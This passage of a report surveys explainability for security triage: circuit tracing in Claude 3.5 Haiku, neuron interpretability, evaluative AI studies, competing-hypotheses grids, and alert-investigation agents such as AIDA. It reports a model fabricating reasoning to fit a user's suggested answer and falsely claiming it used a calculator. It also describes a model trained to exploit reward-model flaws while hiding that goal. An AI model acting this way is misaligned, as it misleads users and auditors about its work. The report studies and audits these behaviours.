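| Cosine of 23,423, times 5, when the user suggests the result is 4 | That the cosine is 0.8 | 4 divided by 5 |

The model had no calculator. In the last case, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, presented 0.8 as the cosine, and multiplied it by 5 to "confirm" the user's answer. If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, which would make the answer about 3.78.

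Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the number the user suggested, and the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new number. On the square root, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

As in the hint tests, varying the suggestion is enough to show that the model depends on it. The internal evidence also shows the step by which the model produced its false working, but not why the model used the suggestion at all. The researchers chose an artificial case and had a good idea of what they would find, so the example doesn't show that they could detect invented reasoning they did not already suspect.

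### How much the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for those prompts the researchers explained only a small part of what the model did. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

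The substitute network itself introduces error. For Haiku, its output differed from the real neurons' output by 21.7% on a normalized measure. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the substitute and the original predicted the same most likely next token only half the time. The test used tokens that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence.

To trace a prompt, the researchers add the difference between the substitute and the original model back in as "error nodes", so that the two outputs match exactly. However, nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace where they came from. In one example from the small model, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with jumbled letters, almost everything on the jumbled words was error, so the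 graph could not show why Haiku refused.

A substitute could match the model's output perfectly and still compute it differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested this on a toy problem with a known solution. The substitute replaced a calculation of several successive steps with a sum of single steps, which gave the right output but hid the steps the model took. The penalty that keeps most features inactive encouraged this replacement. Preliminary evidence suggests that similar distortions occur in real language models.

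Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another therefore also applies here. The main safeguard is that the interventions change the original model, so a false account should eventually lead to a wrong prediction. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers later and much worse many layers later.

A different kind of gap arises because the method takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, and traces only the information that moves between them. When asked which year World War II ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature marking B as the correct option led to the answer, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. A graph for a triage model choosing between "close" and "escalate" based on a long log could easily omit how the model made its choice in the same way.

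### Reading neurons directly

Several research teams argued in 2026 that the substitute network may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with learned features, and they traced circuits directly on the neurons.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to popularize the idea that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but made a broader case against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, since it also responds to foxes and flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Other neurons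 start to detect related things during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata estimates in an essay that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These numbers depend on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as a single function, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

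A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two percentages are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better tools and a different standard for interpretability, although newer models may also be easier to interpret.

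In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a November follow-up that Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written descriptions of neurons. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This test is fairly easy because a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

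Anthropic published related findings the same month in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

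These results make the parts of a network much easier to label, and they remove one source of unfaithfulness if researchers no longer need a substitute. They do less to explain a whole decision. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something quite different in combination with others.

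### Analysts and auditors

An analyst could not use such an account to triage alerts today. Producing one for each of 300 alerts, at three hours apiece, would take 900 hours, while the triage itself would take 75. Alerts also come with far more text than the prompts in these studies, and most organizations cannot inspect the internals of the commercial models they use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular models with public weights, so a company that runs one of those could at least try it. AI agents may reduce the time needed, since they already write descriptions of neurons.

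Faster checks would not remove every difficulty. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which other symptom to check for in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain and high blood pressure. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned the condition. Suppressing them changed the suggestion to loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system, and this showed that the suspected diagnosis drove the original answer. But Haiku named preeclampsia in its next sentence anyway, so a doctor would have learned from the check only that this stated reason was faithful, and would still have had to examine the patient.

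Someone auditing a model can spend days on one question, because the answer may apply to every case the model handles. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Training had also penalized it for mentioning this goal. A feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of 100 when the same text appeared outside a conversation. When asked for a poem, the model tended to add an unrequested verse about the task. Suppressing the features related to the flaws cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

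The researchers knew about that goal in advance, but newer work comes closer to a realistic audit. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* compared neurons before and after a model received extra training, and found that the comparison helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviors. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples, so reading the network is not always the best tool, even for an auditor.

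An auditor of the triage model could use these methods to test whether and how notes from senior staff influence its decisions. If they do, the developer could retrain the model, or the security team could hide such notes from it until it has made a recommendation. Analysts would benefit from either change on every later alert without having to examine the model's circuits themselves.

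## Systems that gather evidence and test rival explanations

Explanation methods mostly supply facts about the detector, but an analyst judging the backup alert mostly needs facts about the transfer. The detector that *PROVEX* builds on can supply these. When it raises an alert, it reconstructs the chain of events behind the alert, which an analyst can check in the logs without knowing anything about the model. *PROVEX* then explains why the detector flagged those events as unusual.

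### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that software should help people test their own ideas instead of recommending an answer and defending it. Miller compares two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always announces the right decision and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and never gives an answer. Most explainable AI works like Bluster. When Miller surveyed an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. However, in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

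Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". In one example, a doctor must choose among seven diagnoses for a mark on a patient's skin. The software highlights three plausible ones without recommending one. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the software lists the evidence for it (the mark's color and position, scarring, occasional bleeding) and against it (an asymmetric shape, itching, a recent change of color). The doctor can then review the evidence for and against the other diagnoses in the same way.

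The design follows research on how experts decide. Experts tend to pick a few likely options by intuition and then check them one at a time. Miller cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists in which those who fixated on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The best performers quickly chose a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, when people have time to explore. A tier 1 analyst with hundreds of alerts a day has little time to explore each one, so the approach seems better suited to the few cases that reach tier 2. Miller also acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

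### Weighing evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that puts a number on each piece of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Here h is a hypothesis and x is a piece of evidence. The weight is positive if x is more common when h is true than when it is false, negative if x is less common, and zero if it is equally common. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, their weights add up.

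In the base-rate example, the odds that an alert was a real attack were 1 to 101, which is −2.0 as a base-10 logarithm. "An unusually large transfer at 3 a.m." has a weight of about zero if thefts and false alarms fit that description equally often. Suppose the data also went to an address outside the company, which is true of 90% of thefts and 0.1% of false alarms. This evidence has a weight of log 900, or 2.95, which brings the total to 0.95, or odds of about 9 to 1 in favor of an attack.

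Le and colleagues tested this on house prices. Participants saw six facts about a house and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. The third group judged prices more accurately than the other two. It relied less on the model's wrong answers than the first group, but also slightly less on its correct ones.

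An independent test found no such benefit. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. The table gives the average squared error of the estimates, known as the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

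| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI made people less accurate. But there is no sign that it helped, and using it took longer than working alone. Of the 91 people who could request evidence, only 57 (63%) opened it for all four strangers. Asking members of the public for four estimates each is also a weak test of a method meant for experts making serious decisions.

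A later experiment looked at how much evidence people require before they act. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. The researchers separated people's ability to tell the cases apart, d′, from their threshold for answering yes, c:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

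c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that people spotted, and F is the share of absent themes they wrongly reported. Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose one analyst escalates 84% of attacks and 16% of harmless alerts, while another escalates 69% and 7%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good at telling attacks from harmless alerts. The first has a threshold of 0 and the second a threshold of about 0.5, so the second analyst needs stronger evidence before escalating.

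Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. But compared with working without AI, recommendations lowered people's thresholds by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered them by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people working without AI. However, they took 48.5 seconds per case, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

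Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. Whether it is a problem depends on the task. People without AI were very reluctant to answer yes. A security team might welcome a tool that made its analysts escalate on weaker evidence, since a missed attack usually does more harm than an unnecessary investigation. The team would still want to choose that threshold deliberately rather than have it change as a side effect of the interface.

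Kornowicz produced the evidence in the house-price and income experiments by sorting SHAP attributions into points for and against, so it came from the models' own inputs. A system built this way could not show an analyst the backup schedule either. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) proposes letting people add their own evidence and dispute the weight the system gives to an item. An analyst could then enter the schedule, but would have to find it first.

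### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have long had a method for comparing rival explanations without software. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, calls it the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the hypotheses and the evidence in a grid and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. According to *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021), the method depends on finding inconsistencies, which is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. A grid for the backup alert might look like this:

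| Evidence | Quarterly backup | Separate theft | Backup redirected by an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gigabytes left the server at 3 a.m. | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The backup program logged a 50-gigabyte job at 3 a.m. | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The data went to the company's usual storage account | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

The size and hour of the transfer fit every hypothesis, so they don't help the analyst choose between them. The destination is the only evidence against a redirected backup, so the analyst should check it most carefully.

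The grid also helps with Directive 203's requirement to assess alternatives. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, note that the method features prominently in American and British handbooks for analysts. Its popularity surprised them because researchers had hardly tested it. They ran one of the few experiments, randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not.

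The evidence so far is mixed at best. On a task with known probabilities, analysts who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were less coherent and slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no set method. In another experiment, the method did not reduce confirmation bias.

Part of the problem may be that the grid leaves out how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. Dhami and colleagues point out that when some hypotheses start out far more likely than others, the method can depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Security alerts are an extreme case, and a grid that treats theft and backup as equally likely ignores the base rate.

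Developers are also trying the method with language models. *Before the Action* (2026) includes the grid among several techniques that models can use to generate hypotheses. But filling in a grid does not by itself find missing evidence. IARPA's REASON program aimed to find evidence that an analyst's draft had omitted. Language-model agents now carry out whole investigations.

### Five ways for an agent to investigate an alert

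In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, published in October 2026, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested how well agents investigate security alerts. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a network under a staged attack, which produced ordinary security alerts. Each agent received one alert, searched the surrounding records with a fixed set of tools, and then dismissed or escalated it. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 belonged to the attack.

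All the agents used GPT-4.1, a language model from April 2025, but they organized their work in five different ways. The simplest ran up to three searches and then gave an answer. The second used each result to choose the next search. The third ran three such investigations and took a majority vote. The last two reviewed their own conclusions, one by criticizing them and the other by writing and answering a list of checking questions.

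The simplest agent did best but still missed 40.4% of the attacks. The agent with the checking questions missed 70.2%, although it processed more than six times as much text.

Across the five agents, 211 of the 602 misses followed investigations that retrieved no records. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, and 30.3% when at least one returned a record. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. If an agent looks for the backup server under the wrong name, it will find no suspicious logins, however many there were. The other 391 misses came after the agent had retrieved at least one record, so empty searches are only part of the explanation.

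Reviewing their own work made the agents worse:

| Method of review | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Criticizing its own conclusion | 16 | 79 |
| Checking questions | 25 | 132 |

The self-critical agent changed its conclusion 95 times, 74 of them without first finding new records. It mostly reinterpreted the evidence it already had. The agents also searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, although nobody may look at a dismissed alert again.

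### A challenger, a judge and a permanent record

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to avoid these failures. It divides the work among three language-model agents and one ordinary program. An investigator decides what to search for, then commits to a conclusion and cites the evidence for it. A challenger sees the conclusion and the evidence, but not the investigator's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A judge then decides the case or sends it back with a list of what is missing. The judge needs stronger justification to dismiss an alert than to escalate one.

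The ordinary program runs the searches and writes the results to a ledger that nobody can overwrite. The ledger separates searches that found records from searches that found nothing and searches that failed to run. It also keeps every conclusion, challenge and decision in order.

In one case, the investigator was 95% confident that seven logins to an email account in three minutes came from an attacker. The challenger pointed out that the ledger contained no failed logins and nothing from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly dismissed the alert.

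On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attacks (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

These results are impressive but come from an unusually narrow test. Two rules, both about errors on a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have missed only 2.2% of the attacks with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Nobody could have chosen this strategy without knowing the answers, but its success shows that the test rarely required an agent to tell an attack from harmless activity that triggered the same rule. Analysts have to do this when, for example, a data theft and a backup raise the same alert. In three cases, an attack alert was identical to a harmless log entry apart from its time and process number,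 and AIDA missed all three.

A second scenario had more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and escalated two of the 317 harmless ones. This is encouraging, though 20 attacks are too few for a precise estimate. AIDA missed one attack because a search was too narrow and returned only the original alert, which all three agents accepted as enough evidence. A separate challenger therefore does not guarantee that the system will detect missing evidence.

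The researchers also removed parts of the system and ran it on 300 of the original alerts. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Agents | Attacks caught (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 50 | 5 |
| Investigator and challenger | 51 | 9 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 |
| All three | 50 | 1 |

The investigator alone caught as many attacks as the full system. In the main test, the judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time dismissing a harmless alert that the investigator would have escalated. The challenge and judgment steps therefore reduced false alarms from 43 to 12.

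The low miss rate must therefore come from how the investigator worked. Its instructions state that failing to find related events does not make an alert harmless, and that signs of an attacker's tools in the alert itself can justify escalation. The researchers refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, so the instructions may suit that scenario particularly well.

Real attacks also made up a far larger share of alerts in the study than in most security operations centers. AIDA escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%. If only one alert in 1,000 were a real attack, AIDA would, at the same error rates, escalate 97 real attacks and about 1,170 harmless alerts out of every 100,000 alerts. Fewer than 8% of the escalated alerts would be real attacks, compared with 95% in the study.

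In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested a similar division of labor on records of alerts from real companies. Separate agents looked up user accounts, devices and logs, and another combined their findings. The false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but each alert took about two and a half minutes instead of 45 seconds. Several of the researchers work for a security vendor, and their main results omit the share of real attacks the system missed.

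### Retrieval and citations

An agent can also search documents, such as a company's backup policy or an archive of intelligence reports. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages related to a question, then gives them to a language model, which writes an answer and cites the passages. *Enhancing RAG for Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the National Security Agency's journal *The Next Wave*, describes prototypes built for intelligence work.

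Its main finding is that the answer depends heavily on the search method. A language model, GPT-4o, answered 120 questions twice, once using passages found by matching keywords and once using passages found by comparing meanings. GPT-4o then judged each pair, preferring the answers from the meaning search for 56 questions and those from the keyword search for 22, with 42 ties. A different model, Mixtral 8x7B, also preferred the answers from the meaning search, by 56 to 25. Both judges tended to favor whichever answer they saw first, so the researchers counted a win only if a judge chose the same answer in both orders.

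One prototype decides how secret each statement in a government document is. It splits the document into single statements, retrieves the relevant rules for each, and has the model explain its decision and cite the rules it used. An official can then read the cited rules and judge whether they apply to the statement, which may matter more in practice than seeing how the model reached its decision. The article says users can trace the model's logic back to the rules, but that claim is too strong because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

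A second prototype answers questions about a large set of documents. It could find the departure time of a flight to Denver, but struggled to list every product mentioned across the collection. It might also fail to connect two people through a third if the relevant documents arrived in separate batches. Such answers could be incomplete even if every citation in them was accurate.

The model may also write things that none of the passages support. To catch these, the researchers extract the individual claims from both the summary and its sources and compare them. One method turns a claim into a question, answers it from the other text, and checks whether the answers match. Another converts each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how close two lists are:

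similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and a result of 1 means they point in the same direction. A display then marks direct matches in green, similar claims in purple and claims without a source in yellow. However, a claim can be similar to a source that doesn't support it. For example, "The backup ran on schedule" and "The backup did not run on schedule" may score as close matches because they share a subject and nearly all their words.

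A genuine source can also support a weaker claim than the one it is cited for. For example, a model might write "The transfer was the quarterly backup" and cite a real entry in the schedule that shows only that a backup was due.

The same issue of the journal reports on a 2024 summer workshop where researchers looked for citations that contradicted the summary and found that they were rare. Requiring more citations could make contradictions more common, but it also reduced the number of invented claims. The journal gives no rate for either effect. A low rate of contradictions would also be weak evidence that citations support their claims, because a cited passage can be irrelevant without contradicting the summary.

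### Following the backup alert to the schedule

The tools that AIDA used held no maintenance or change records, so it could not have found the backup schedule. Tsegai and colleagues note that developers could add such records without changing the rest of the design. With access to them, an agent might leave this evidence trail, a record of which sources it consulted, what they returned and which conclusion each supports:

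| Step | Source | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert | 50 gigabytes left the file server at 3 a.m. | Backup or theft |
| 2 | Backup schedule | Quarterly job for this server at 3 a.m., usually 45 to 55 gigabytes | Backup |
| 3 | Network log | Data went to one storage account | Nothing yet |
| 4 | List of company accounts | The account belongs to the company | Backup |
| 5 | Change records, last 90 days | No entries for this job | Weak support for backup |
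| 6 | Login records | Search failed | Nothing |

Suppose the investigator proposes to dismiss the alert. The challenger points out that step 6 failed, so nobody has established who started the job. The judge sends the case back. A new search finds that the usual backup program started the job and that there were no unusual logins that week, so the judge dismisses the alert.

An analyst who doubts the decision can open the schedule and compare it with the alert in a minute or so, without repeating the whole investigation. The trail makes the answer easier to check, like the highlighted path through a maze in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The trail isn't proof, because an intruder could have edited the schedule or taken over the company's storage account. Nobody has yet tested whether AIDA's ledger saves analysts time or helps them catch the system's mistakes.

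The search trail is reliable evidence of what the system consulted if ordinary software records each search as it happens. A language model's own account of its searches would be much weaker evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator when it had none, and a triage model could write that it had checked a schedule it never opened. With an automatic record, an auditor can see that the search took place, read what it returned and run it again.

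The trail doesn't show why the model weighed the evidence as it did. Suppose the alert came with the shift lead's note attributing it to the backup. The note alone might have led the model to dismiss the alert and then search for records that agreed. The trail would have the same six entries if the dismissal had depended on the schedule and not on the note. Running the case again without the note would show whether the note mattered, and the same test works for the schedule entry.

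For this alert, the answer may make little difference, because genuine records justify closing the case regardless of why the model closed it. It matters much more for the next alert, when the shift lead may be wrong and the agent may stop searching as soon as it finds one record that supports the lead's view.
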